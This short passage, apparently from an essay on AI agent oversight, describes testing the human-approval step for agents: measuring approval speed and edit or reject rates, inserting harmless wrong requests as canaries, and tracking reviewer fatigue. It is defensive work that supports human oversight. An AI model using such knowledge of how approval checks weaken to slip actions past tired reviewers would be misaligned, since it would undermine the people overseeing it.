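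The step where a person confirms an action needs its own test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how quickly people approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. It also suggests inserting harmless but clearly wrong requests, which the software blocks even if the reviewer approves them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how approval rates change as reviewers tire, and moving people between tasks. A company can rotate its staff this way, but a personal assistant has only one user, so its developer has to reduce the number of questions instead.
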